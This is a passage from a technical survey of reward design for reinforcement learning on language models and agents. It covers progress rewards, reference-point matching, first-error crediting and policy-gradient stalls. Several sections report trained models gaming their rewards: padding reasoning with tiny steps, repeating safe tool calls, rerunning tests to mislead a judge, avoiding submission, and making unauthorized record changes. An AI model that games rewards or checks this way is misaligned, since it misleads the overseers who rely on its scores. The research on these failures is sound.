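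Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed measuring progress with a second model, which they call the prover. Let $s_h$ be the problem together with the steps written so far, and $a_h$ the next step. The progress of that step is

$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h) = Q^\mu(s_h,a_h) - V^\mu(s_h),$$

where $V^\mu(s_h)$ is the chance that the prover $\mu$ reaches the right answer from $s_h$, and $Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)$ is its chance after the extra step. A step can be wrong and still make progress. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer.

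During training, each step receives

$$Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s_h,a_h).$$

The first term is the policy's own chance of success after the step, which the outcome reward estimates. The second is progress under the prover, weighted by $\alpha$. This second term doesn't depend on how the rollout ends, so it can still produce an update when every attempt in a group fails. In the ten-test programming example, the attempt at the general algorithm crashed, but its opening lines would get credit if the prover could complete the algorithm from them.

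Progress is a difference between two values, as in potential-based shaping, but here each step is rewarded for its own gain, even if later steps lose it. If the reward for a step also included the progress of all later steps, the sum would be the final outcome minus $V^\mu(s_h)$. Since $V^\mu(s_h)$ is fixed before the model chooses the step, it would only act as a baseline and add no information. Rewarding each gain separately makes the reward useful on failed attempts, but the shaping theorem's guarantee no longer holds. For example, a prover that is good at algebra could steer the policy away from a geometric method that suits the policy better.

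### How strong the prover should be

Using the policy itself as the prover adds nothing on average, because outcome-only training already makes a step more likely to the extent that it raises the policy's own chance of success. Setlur and colleagues point out that VinePPO, published at about the same time, is this special case. The step rewards that Singh and colleagues tested also came from the model's own continuations, which may be one reason they gained so little per update.

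A very strong prover doesn't help either. It can complete the divisibility proof from scratch, so its chance of success barely changes after any step. A very weak prover's chance barely changes either, because it fails from any point in the proof. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, the policy learned to restate the question and never solved it.

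They make a prover of adjustable strength by giving the policy $K$ tries and counting it as successful if any try works. If each try succeeds with probability $Q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. The table shows how much progress two steps make when measured with this prover.

| Policy's chance before and after the step | $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 5% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
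| 30% → 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |

Giving the prover many tries makes progress easier to detect on a hard problem but harder to detect on an easier one. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search through possible solutions, 4 tries worked better for their smallest model than 2 or 32. But if the policy never succeeds from any point, this prover detects no progress for any number of tries $K$, and a different model has to serve as the prover.

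The prover need not be better than the policy. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy of an idealized learner that knows every probability exactly. The bound rises as the prover's progress scores differ more between the steps the policy might take, and falls as the prover and the policy disagree more about which steps help.

### What progress rewards achieved

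Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They trained another model to predict the prover's chance of success, so that they didn't have to run the prover during reinforcement learning. Progress rewards beat outcome-only reward by about 7 percentage points for both sizes and needed about a sixth as many updates to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies and continued to help after they outperformed it, which happened early in training.

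Pass@$k$ also rose by more than 7 points for the smaller model at every $k$ up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this gain to exploration, because the policy keeps producing promising first steps even when the rest of the attempt goes wrong. Pass-rate reward did worse in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where pass@16 fell slightly.

The sixfold saving counts only the policy's updates. To train each predictor, the researchers collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and estimated the chance of success from each with 20 continuations, or about 6 million continuations. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used 10,000 batches of 32, or 320,000 attempts. A developer can reuse a predictor for several runs, but for a single run, training the predictor could easily take more computation than it saves. Singh and colleagues counted this kind of computation and found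 no reliable advantage over outcome-only reward.

Prediction errors are another weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Save the Good Prefix* that process scores are often biased and hard to check, since a step rarely has a well-defined true score.

### Counting points from a reference solution

A reference solution can replace the prover. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) divides such a solution into reasoning points, intermediate results that later steps can use without deriving them again. In one of the paper's word problems, Pine Ridge has 4 eagles, Beverly Forest has 4 more than Pine Ridge, and the task is to find the number of adult animals in Beverly Forest. The reference solution has four points: the 4 eagles in Pine Ridge, the 8 eagles in Beverly Forest, the total of 8 animals, and the final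 answer in the required format.

Let $\phi(s)$ be the number of reference points that an attempt has reached by state $s$. The reward for a segment of the attempt is the number of points it adds:

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t).$$

Repeating a result earns nothing, and neither does a true statement that matches no point. An attempt that finds the eagles in Pine Ridge and then goes wrong earns 1 out of 4.

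This count alone would penalize a model that found the answer by a new route, because it might match only the last point and score lower than a failed attempt that followed most of the reference. Fu and colleagues therefore build a graph that records which points depend on which. A point counts as reached once the model has reached every point that depends on it, because it is no longer needed. Every point in the reference leads to the final answer, so a model that reaches the answer gets full credit.

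They conclude in their Proposition 4.1 that the best policies are the same as under outcome-only reward, provided that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The proof is short. An attempt starts with no points, so its rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\bigr] = \phi(s_T).$$

With $n$ points, this total is $n$ if the attempt reaches the goal and at most $n-1$ if it doesn't. So a policy averages $n$ only if it reaches the goal every time, which is also the only way to average 1 under outcome-only reward. If such policies exist, they are the best ones under both rewards.

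### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose a problem is worth ten points and a model can attempt it in two ways. The safe way always earns eight points but never solves the problem. The risky way solves it half the time, which earns ten points, and otherwise earns two.

| Attempt | Average points | Average outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8 | 0 |
| Risky | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 0.5 |

The reward for points favours the attempt that never solves the problem. As with pass-rate reward, the risky attempt earns more only if its success rate is above a threshold, here 75%.

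This doesn't contradict the proposition. If the model could learn to make the risky attempt succeed every time, the resulting policy would earn 10 points and be the best under both rewards. But the proposition doesn't show that training will reach this policy from a success rate of 50%. And if no policy can succeed more than 70% of the time, the assumption fails, and the policy with the most points never solves the problem.

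An extra reward for reaching the goal, like the one in VeRPO, lowers the success rate above which the risky attempt beats the safe one. If reaching the goal earned 20 instead of 10, that rate would fall to one third.

The assumption can fail in ordinary training too. Fu and colleagues note that when the length limit is too short for a full solution, the model can at best collect points. The proof also depends on the final answer covering every other point, which the dependency graph may not ensure. For mathematics problems, a language model builds the graph under instructions that a final answer should not make specific derivations obsolete. With such a graph, a correct answer reached by a new method could still earn less than a failed attempt that follows the reference.

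### Less noise on long tasks

Fu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how reliably a few rollouts show which way to change the model. They compare the size of the average update with how much the update varies randomly between rollouts. They assume that once the model has reached everything a point depends on, it reaches that point with a fixed probability $p$, independently of the rest. The table leaves out constant factors.

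| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio with $n$ points | Change from 10 to 40 points at $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | $p^{n/2}$ | Falls by a factor of 28 |
| Points, one score per rollout | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Halves |
| Points, one score per turn, independent subtasks | $\sqrt{n}$ | Doubles |
| Points, one score per turn, each subtask needs the previous one | Constant | None |

Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so reducing it by a factor of 28 would take about 800 times as many. Scoring each turn separately helps because a success in one turn no longer rewards a mistake in another. The benefit is smaller if many points depend on getting past a single bottleneck, since the model then tends to earn all of them or none.

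The theorem is about noise, but a plateau can have other causes. It assumes that the model has a fixed probability of earning each point, so it leaves out the choice between a safe attempt and a risky one. The version with separate scores also credits each turn only with the points reached in that turn. When every subtask depends on the previous one, the model also loses all the later points after an early mistake, but this reward doesn't count them against the turn with the mistake.

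Two sets of experiments match the theorem's two kinds of task. In Multi-Countdown, the model solves several independent puzzles, each of which asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers to reach a target. In the matrix task, it applies a series of operations, such as rotations and reflections, each to the result of the last. Rewarding points worked better than rewarding only the outcome on both tasks, and the gap widened as the tasks got longer, though more slowly on the matrix task. Both tasks are the easiest case for partial credit, because the points are the subtasks themselves and a full solution has to include every one of them.

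### Results on mathematics

GSM-Infinite generates word problems, such as the one about the eagles, with a chosen number of operations. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on these problems and used a language model to judge which points an attempt had reached. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after 400 million training tokens.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
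|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome-only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Likelihood of the reference solution | 82.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Points, one score per rollout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On the shortest problems, outcome-only reward worked well and awarding points by segment did slightly worse. On longer problems, awarding points did clearly better. Rewarding correctness did worse than outcome-only reward at every length, which fits the argument about idle steps. But the correctness judge was also given each segment without the ones before it, which may also have contributed to the worse results.

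All the trained rewards in these runs included an extra reward for the right final answer. Without it, the model trained on points solved 6.3% of the 24-operation problems, about the same as before training. So the points worked only alongside a separate reward for full solutions, much as VeRPO's weighted tests worked best with one. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, also reduced the score on the 24-operation problems, to 7.1%.

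The results on real mathematics problems are mixed. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on problems from the Polaris collection. On held-out problems, pass@1 was 45.9% with points and 44.1% with outcome-only reward. Training with points also did better on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (37.9% versus 35.4%), but worse on the 2025 AIME, another competition (53.5% versus 56.0%).

A harder test used 382 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 16 times each but could sometimes solve after reading ten paragraphs of a solution. Training attempts were limited to 4,096 tokens, and before training, the model solved none of the problems within that limit. The researchers then tested the trained models with a limit four times as high.

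| Training method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Outcome-only reward | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Correctness of each segment | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Hints (POPE) | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Points, without credit for obsolete points | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Points | 3.5 | 14.8 |

Here the model learned from partial credit when it had almost no full solutions to learn from, and it turned some of that progress into full solutions once it had more room. The absolute numbers are small, and the evaluation appears to use the training problems, so memorization may explain some of the gain.

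The comparison with POPE may also be unfair. Fu and colleagues' version tells the model not to repeat the hint. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, that instruction made the model do worse when it had no hints. Fu and colleagues' version also uses one paragraph as the hint for every problem, instead of adjusting the hint's length to each problem.

With a training limit of 8,192 tokens, the model trained with points reached a pass@1 of 3.9%, compared with 4.1% without credit for obsolete points. That credit, which the proof depends on, therefore made little difference at this limit. The model often guessed an answer early and stopped, which Fu and colleagues attribute to pressure to finish within the limit.

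### Crediting the steps before the first error

Many developers have neither a reference solution nor the computing power to estimate progress. Liu and colleagues use a process reward model only to locate the first error. They inspected 3,000 failed attempts and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps.

To find out whether these beginnings were useful, they had a model attempt 30 AIME problems 32 times each, then continue 32 times from the correct part of every failed attempt. On eight problems, all the original attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because continuing from 32 failures gives the model up to 1,024 more attempts at a problem, and some of those might have succeeded even if the model had started from scratch.

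In their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), every token of a correct solution scores 1. In a failed attempt, the tokens before the first error score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The baseline is the mean of the attempts' average scores. Suppose four attempts fail, with 40%, 40%, 20% and 0% of their tokens before the first error. Their average scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the baseline is 0.125. Subtracting it gives the tokens before an error an advantage of +0.375 and the rest an advantage of −0.125.

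If three of the four attempts had succeeded instead, and the failed attempt were correct for 40% of its length, the baseline would be 0.8. Even the correct tokens in that attempt would then have an advantage of −0.3. For a model that already followed instructions well, Liu and colleagues replaced such negative values with zero.

VPPO still rewards correctness, so steps that make no progress can earn credit. In an early version, the model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps. Most of them came before the first error, so more of the text earned a reward. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the end of the correct portion, over a stretch as long as the problem statement. This removes the benefit of adding small steps just before an error, but a model could still pad the start of its solution with true statements.

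The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across eight mathematics benchmarks. Two other methods also use step scores, but they give every token in an attempt the same advantage.

| Model | Outcome-only reward | Average step score added | Reward based on share of correct steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
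| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher on average than outcome-only reward, although it did slightly worse on some benchmarks. Giving the whole attempt credit for its correct steps usually did worse than giving no partial credit, probably because it also rewards the text after the mistake. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, VPPO raised pass@128 by 2.5 to 6.6 points, but for Qwen3-4B, pass@8 and pass@16 fell by almost a point. Finding the errors takes less compute than sampling continuations, and it lengthened each training step by only about 10%.

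## Telling a wrongly weighted reward from a true local optimum

Giving easy tests less weight, switching to outcome-only reward, or adding progress rewards can each get a model to stop settling for partial answers. But the fact that one of these works doesn't tell a developer why the model had settled for them. The table gives four possible reasons. In each example, the short program for the easy cases always earns 0.7 and a full solution earns 1.

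| Case | What holds the model back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly weighted reward | A partial policy has the highest average reward the model can get | Even after the best possible training, the general algorithm works only 60% of the time and otherwise crashes, so it averages 0.6 |
| Local optimum | Full solving would earn the most, but the updates never lead there | The model can get from the short program to a full solution only through policies that average 0.5 or less |
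| Slow learning | The updates lead to full solving, but the run ends first | The full solution needs 16,700 updates to become likely, and the run lasts 768 |
| Out of reach | The model can't write a full solution, or never samples one | One attempt in a billion succeeds, so a run of a million attempts has a 0.1% chance of finding a full solution |

Pass-rate reward is wrongly weighted in this sense less often than it seems, because a policy that solves the problem every time earns more than any partial policy. The risk threshold compares the short program with the model's current success rate. If that rate could rise from 5% to 100%, full solving already earns the highest reward, and the difficulty is getting the model to learn it. New weights may still help, because they change how training proceeds as well as which policy earns the most.

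### When a plateau is not a local optimum

At a local optimum, no small change improves the average reward. For the maze agent at the wall, a small change means stopping a little further along. For a model that writes programs, it means a small shift in probability between whole programs, since policy-gradient methods change those probabilities and don't edit the programs. The model therefore doesn't have to pass through the programs between the short one and a full solution, even if every small edit to the short program fails more tests.

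The simplest policy has a separate adjustable score $z_y$ for every possible answer $y$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $\pi(y) = e^{z_y}/\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$. If $V$ is the average reward, raising one score changes it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,[\,r(y) - V\,].$$

This rate is positive for the best answer until the policy is perfect. Suppose the policy writes the short program 99.99% of the time and a full solution 0.01% of the time. The average reward is 0.70003, and raising the full solution's score increases it at a rate of 0.00003. The rate is tiny but positive, so a small change still helps and the policy is not at a local optimum.

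*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that gradient ascent on such a policy eventually reaches the best one, even in tasks with many steps, if there are finitely many situations and actions. The proof assumes exact gradients, small enough updates, and some chance of starting an attempt in each situation. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that after $t$ updates, the gap to the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

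The constant in that rate can be very large, because the gradient is close to zero when the best answer is improbable. The table shows how long training takes when the full solution and the short program are the only two answers, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1.

| Starting probability of the full solution | Updates to reach 50% if the short program earns 0.7 | Updates to reach 50% if it earns 0 |
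|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 56 |
| 0.01% | 16,700 | 5,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1.67 million | 500,000 |

Removing the partial credit makes learning about three times as fast, but lowering the best answer's starting probability a hundredfold slows it by a factor of about a hundred. With more than two answers, a mediocre one can first push the best one's probability down further. Shang and colleagues use this effect to prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time.

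Training can take far longer on tasks with many steps. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a task with at most three actions in each situation. Training on it can take exponential time or longer, even with exact gradients and equal starting probabilities for all actions. The main situations form a chain. Ignoring constant factors, the number of updates needed to learn what to do in one of them is at least the number needed two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one situation takes 1,000 updates, those two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

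The researchers designed this task to be hard, so it doesn't show how slow learning usually is. They also point out that natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, avoids the exponential slowdown.

### Sampling, shared parameters and short runs

In practice, developers estimate the gradient from sampled attempts, which slows learning further. Each time the remaining gap halves, the bound on the number of updates doubles with exact gradients, but *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) reports that it quadruples with sampled ones.

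A sampled gradient can also be exactly zero where the true gradient is only small. If every step offers four actions and only one is right, a model choosing at random gets 20 steps right about once in a trillion attempts. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model that finds paths through a graph. They prove that policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0, and no other term in the objective, has the same loss as fine-tuning on the correct paths the model sampled. The model learns nothing from paths it never samples, so learning that would be slow with exact gradients may not happen at all.

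A language model also has no separate score for each answer. An update that makes one program more likely changes the probabilities of others, and this can create true local optima. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four answers, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and only two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. The answers' scores are $-2b$, $b$, $-a$ and $2a$, in that order. Starting from $a=6$ and $b=8$, policy gradient converges to the answer with reward 8.

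The best answer becomes more likely than the second-best only when $b$ is negative. At $b=0$, the average reward is at most 7.66 for any $a$. The average reward must therefore fall before it can rise from 8 to 9, and ordinary policy gradient with small steps never lowers it. Natural policy gradient reaches 9 from the same starting point, but it gets stuck at 8 on a variant of the problem that ordinary policy gradient solves. Whether training gets stuck therefore depends on the update rule as well as the reward.

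### Answers that pull each other up or down

Shang and colleagues show how partial credit can cause a similar failure. In their simplified policy, each answer has a fixed list of features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. An update that raises one answer's score also raises another's if the inner product of their features is positive, and lowers it if the inner product is negative.

Suppose a full solution earns 1, the short program 0.7 and a crash 0, with starting probabilities of 3%, 60% and 37%. The feature lists of the full solution and the short program have length 1 and an overlap of −0.5. The crash's list has length 0.5 and overlaps with neither. At the start, the full solution's own reward raises its score at a rate of 0.016, but reinforcing the short program lowers it at a rate of 0.075. A proposition by Shang and colleagues shows that the average reward in this case never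 reaches 0.7, however long training lasts, even though some parameter settings make the full solution almost certain.

If the short program earned 0, training from the same starting point would lead to the full solution, because both effects would then raise the full solution's score. Even when the short program earns 0.7, the policy isn't strictly in a local optimum, since raising the full solution's score while holding the other two fixed would increase the average reward all the way to 1. The updates never do this because they follow the steepest direction, which favours the short program. A developer watching the scores couldn't tell this from a true local optimum.

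When the overlap is positive, learning the mediocre answer can instead help the policy learn the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that if the overlap is strong enough, giving the mediocre answer a low reward can keep the policy from ever settling on the best one. So partial credit might help when the partial program is a buggy version of the general algorithm, and might do harm when it is a list of special cases. This extrapolates from a theory that assumes fixed features, exact gradients and a single prompt.

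It is hard to tell from the features alone whether training will get stuck. Mei and colleagues state two conditions that should together guarantee that training reaches the best answer. Each answer must overlap more with itself than with any other, and some setting of the parameters must score the answers in the order of their rewards. The three answers above appear to meet both conditions and still fail, so the conditions are not a reliable test.

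A short run cannot show that a model is stuck in a local optimum, because slow learning looks the same until the rate of full solutions starts to rise. Anyone who had stopped Sun and colleagues' run on the HAS puzzles 400 steps after the switch would have concluded that the model was stuck.

### When step rewards keep the right ranking

A wrongly weighted reward is the one case that a developer can, in principle, rule out before training. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for rewards on intermediate steps. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far in an attempt. For each possible next action, work out the highest expected total of step rewards that the agent could still collect after taking it. The actions with the highest total form the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{step}}(h)$. The actions that allow the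 best expected final outcome form the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$. Every policy that maximises the step rewards also maximises the outcome if and only if

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every } h.$$

Suppose an agent has written the short program and can either submit it for 0.7 partial credit or replace it with the general algorithm. If the replacement works at best 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, submitting maximises expected partial credit, but only replacing can produce a full solution, so the condition fails. If the replacement could work 80% of the time, the condition would hold at this point. At exactly 70% the two choices tie, so an agent that maximises expected partial credit may do either.

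The condition concerns the total reward over the rest of the attempt, so a low reward for one useful step does no harm if later rewards make up for it. It nearly restates what a correct ranking means, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, because the model can still get stuck in a local optimum. Checking the condition requires knowing the best continuation from every point. Wu and colleagues could compute that in a small task where an agent chooses tools to identify a hidden target, but nobody can do so for ordinary programming problems.

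### Experiments that separate the cases

Four experiments can narrow down the cause of a plateau. The table shows what to expect from each.

| Experiment | Wrongly weighted reward | Local optimum | Slow learning | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score a full-solving policy under the training reward | Lower than the partial policy | Higher | Higher | Higher, if another source can supply one |
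| Continue training from that policy | Drifts back to partial answers | Stays | Stays | Stays, if the model can represent it |
| Change only the weights | May start solving | May start solving | Changes speed | Still no full solutions |
| Change only the exploration | Finds full solutions but drops them | May escape | Speeds up | Starts solving if it only lacked samples |

Scoring a policy that fully solves the problems takes the least compute of these tests, because it needs no training. Its average reward over all the training problems should be compared with that of the partial-credit policy, and it has to be a policy that the model could learn. OpenAI's boat-racing agent is an example of a wrongly weighted reward under this test, because it scored more by circling than it could have by finishing the race.

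The HAS puzzles give the opposite result. The policy that solved nearly all of them after the switch to outcome-only reward would also earn close to the maximum pass-rate reward, more than the policy on the plateau earned. The model could evidently represent this better policy too. The remaining explanations for the plateau are a local optimum, slow learning or too few sampled solutions.

The second experiment would continue training that model with pass-rate reward switched back on. If the model kept solving the puzzles, this would confirm that the reward's ranking was sound. The model should still fail sometimes at the start, because GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds, whatever the reward. A second run that continues with outcome-only reward would show whether any decline comes from pass-rate reward or from unstable training. Even a clear result would not distinguish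 a local optimum from slow learning, since a policy that fully solves the puzzles is stable in both cases.

Shang and colleagues changed only the weights in their experiments with two constraints. Under partial credit, the model sometimes learned only the easier constraint. In those cases it learned both under the binary reward, so it could find responses that satisfy both. Such a response earns 1 under either reward, so a wrong ranking is unlikely to explain the failure under partial credit. Either a local optimum or slow learning could explain it.

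Wu and colleagues also varied the rewards in their tool-selection task. As they brought the step rewards' ranking of actions closer to the ranking by outcome, the trained models' decisions shifted in the same direction. We would expect this if the original step rewards were wrongly weighted, but an improvement after a change of weights is generally weak evidence about the cause. Setting the short program's reward to 0 would help both when the general algorithm can never work more than 60% of the time and when a negative overlap holds back a reliable full solution.

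A developer can change only the exploration by keeping the reward and giving the model more attempts, more varied sampling or hints. Qu and colleagues did this with outcome-only reward, and their hints helped on hard problems, so a shortage of successful samples had held the model back on some of them. Under pass-rate reward, the same comparison would also test the reward. If the model found full solutions with hints and kept writing them without hints, the reward's ranking would be sound. If it went back to the short program, either the ranking or the direction of the updates would be wrong.

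To tell slow learning from a local optimum, researchers need a finer measurement, such as the log-probability of a known full solution, which can rise long before the model samples one. A steady rise suggests slow learning, but a fall is ambiguous because, in the case for which Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall, the best answer also loses probability before it recovers. In the gradient probe by Li, Liu and colleagues, the log-probability barely moved, which is consistent with either very slow learning or a local optimum.

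## Small step rewards in long agent tasks

An agent that takes dozens of turns can stall for the same reasons as a model that writes one program, but it has more ways to collect partial credit. Full solutions also become rarer as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the attempt, it completes a 20-step task 12% of the time and a 40-step task 1.5% of the time. In a group of four rollouts, the chance that all four fail is 60% on the shorter task and 94% on the longer one.

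Developers therefore often add a small reward for each turn, subgoal or tool call (an instruction the agent sends to other software, such as a database lookup). These rewards also help separate useful turns from useless ones during training, which outcome-only GRPO can't do.

Step rewards can recreate the problem of the boat that circled for points, because an agent can often repeat an action and collect the reward again.

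### How agents collect rewards without finishing

The simplest way for an agent to exploit step rewards is to repeat a safe call. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a reward of 0.1 for every turn with a valid tool call, capped at a total of 1 so that the agent doesn't gain from endless meaningless calls. Success adds 1 and failure subtracts 1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the cap limits a failed attempt to a total of 0, while a successful one earns at least 1. But an agent that always fails still gains from each of its first ten valid calls.

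*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of a similar trick with rewards for good working habits. For example, a language model judges whether the agent keeps fixing and retesting a program, but the agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The paper counters this with automatic checks for repeated or empty commands. These checks can only subtract reward, so the agent can't gain reward from them.

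An agent may also never submit its work. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train agents to repair software. An agent earned 10 if its repair passed the tests and 0 if it failed. It lost 1 for submitting no change to the code and 2 for never submitting. It also earned step rewards, including 0.1 for each correctly formatted action, so 20 such actions cancelled the penalty for never submitting.

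The researchers compared this reward with a gated version, which gave the step rewards only if the agent submitted a change. The table shows averages over three runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | Submitted (%) | Changed the code (%) | Fixed the fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Ungated step rewards, 100 updates | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gated step rewards, 75 updates | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
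| Gated step rewards, 100 updates | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

With ungated rewards, the agent almost stopped submitting. The gate prevented this, but the agent fixed no more faults than before. After 75 updates, at least 71% of its attempts ended with a submission that changed nothing, probably because an empty submission scored 1 point higher than no submission. That 1-point difference is itself partial credit.

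Gating worked better in *OpenReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge long answers after looking up evidence. The model earns its tool-use reward only if its final judgment is correct. It searched too much without this condition and too little when only the outcome was rewarded.

Subgoals can also be so easy that reaching them doesn't predict success. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents to handle airline customers' requests. The first set of step rewards gave 1.0 for a call that matched the reference solution and 0.3 for any call that only read information, but read-only calls were equally common in successful and failed attempts. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 58% of the test tasks before training, 54% after training with these rewards, and 68% after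 training on outcomes alone.

Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of that 14-point gap to a lower learning rate, which leaves about 4 points for the rewards and all other causes. They then set each step reward according to how strongly that kind of call correlated with success, which reduced the reward for reading to zero. The resulting model reached 69.5%, but it beat the model trained with outcome-only reward by just three of the 200 test conversations.

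### How GRPO enlarges a small reward

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's normalization cancels the small size of a step reward, such as 0.1 compared with 1 for success, just as it does with scaled-down partial credit for programs. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four failed attempts whose step rewards total 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.148.

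| Total step reward | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage, rewards divided by 10 | Mean subtracted only | Mean subtracted only, rewards divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +1.18 | +1.18 | +0.175 | +0.0175 |
| −0.10 | −1.52 | −1.52 | −0.225 | −0.0225 |
| 0.20 | +0.51 | +0.51 | +0.075 | +0.0075 |
| 0.10 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.025 | −0.0025 |

Dividing every reward by ten leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. In general, if $s_i$ is the total step reward of attempt $i$ before weighting and $\lambda$ is the weight, the advantage in an all-fail group is

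$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s+\varepsilon} \approx \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals. The weight cancels unless it is so small that the constant $\varepsilon$ matters. It also has some effect if the group contains another reward or penalty of similar size.

If the first attempt had also completed the task and earned another 1, its GRPO advantage would be +1.70, not much more than the +1.18 it receives as the best of four failures. With only the mean subtracted, completing the task would raise its advantage from +0.175 to +0.925. GRPO therefore gives the best of several failures almost as large an advantage as a success, and on hard tasks, groups in which every attempt fails are far more common than groups with a success.

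### Voice agents that improved with step rewards

Fan and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests entirely by voice. The agent listens to a simulated caller, looks up and changes records in a database, and succeeds only if it meets every requirement. Before training, it misheard a name, number or similar detail in 32% of attempts. One wrong digit could make a database call fail, and the agent often repeated the failing call until it ran out of steps.

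When the reward depended only on the outcome and each group had four attempts, 16% of groups produced an update. The researchers raised this share to 99.6% by adding 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracting 0.1 for each failed one. In training, they normalized the discounted reward from each turn onwards, so the four totals above are a simplification.

They tested the agent on τ-Voice, a separate benchmark with different voices, telephone-quality sound and its own simulated callers.

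| Measure on τ-Voice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, one attempt each | 24% | 53% |
| Tasks with an unauthorized change to records | 23% | 10% |
| Tasks with a repeated failing call | 14% | 5% |
| Average turns per task | 26 | 24 |

Ignoring discounting, the agent would have earned 5 points by repeating a valid lookup for all 50 permitted steps, but only 2 by completing the task after ten successful calls. It instead completed more tasks in slightly fewer turns. The penalty for failed calls may have helped by reducing the reward for the most common loop.

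This shows that small step rewards under GRPO don't always ruin an agent, but not that they caused the improvement, since Fan and colleagues report no τ-Voice score for an agent trained only on outcomes. Their outcome-only training still produced updates from 16% of groups, so it might also have improved the agent. The benchmark also uses the same underlying tasks as the training environment, although the conversations differ.

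### Agents rewarded for predicting what comes next

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested the rescaling directly. The study includes 74 training runs, a few unfinished, on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Others used WebShop, a simulated online store, or a synthetic task with hidden rules. Wang publicly registered predictions before the corresponding runs finished, and some of those predictions were wrong.

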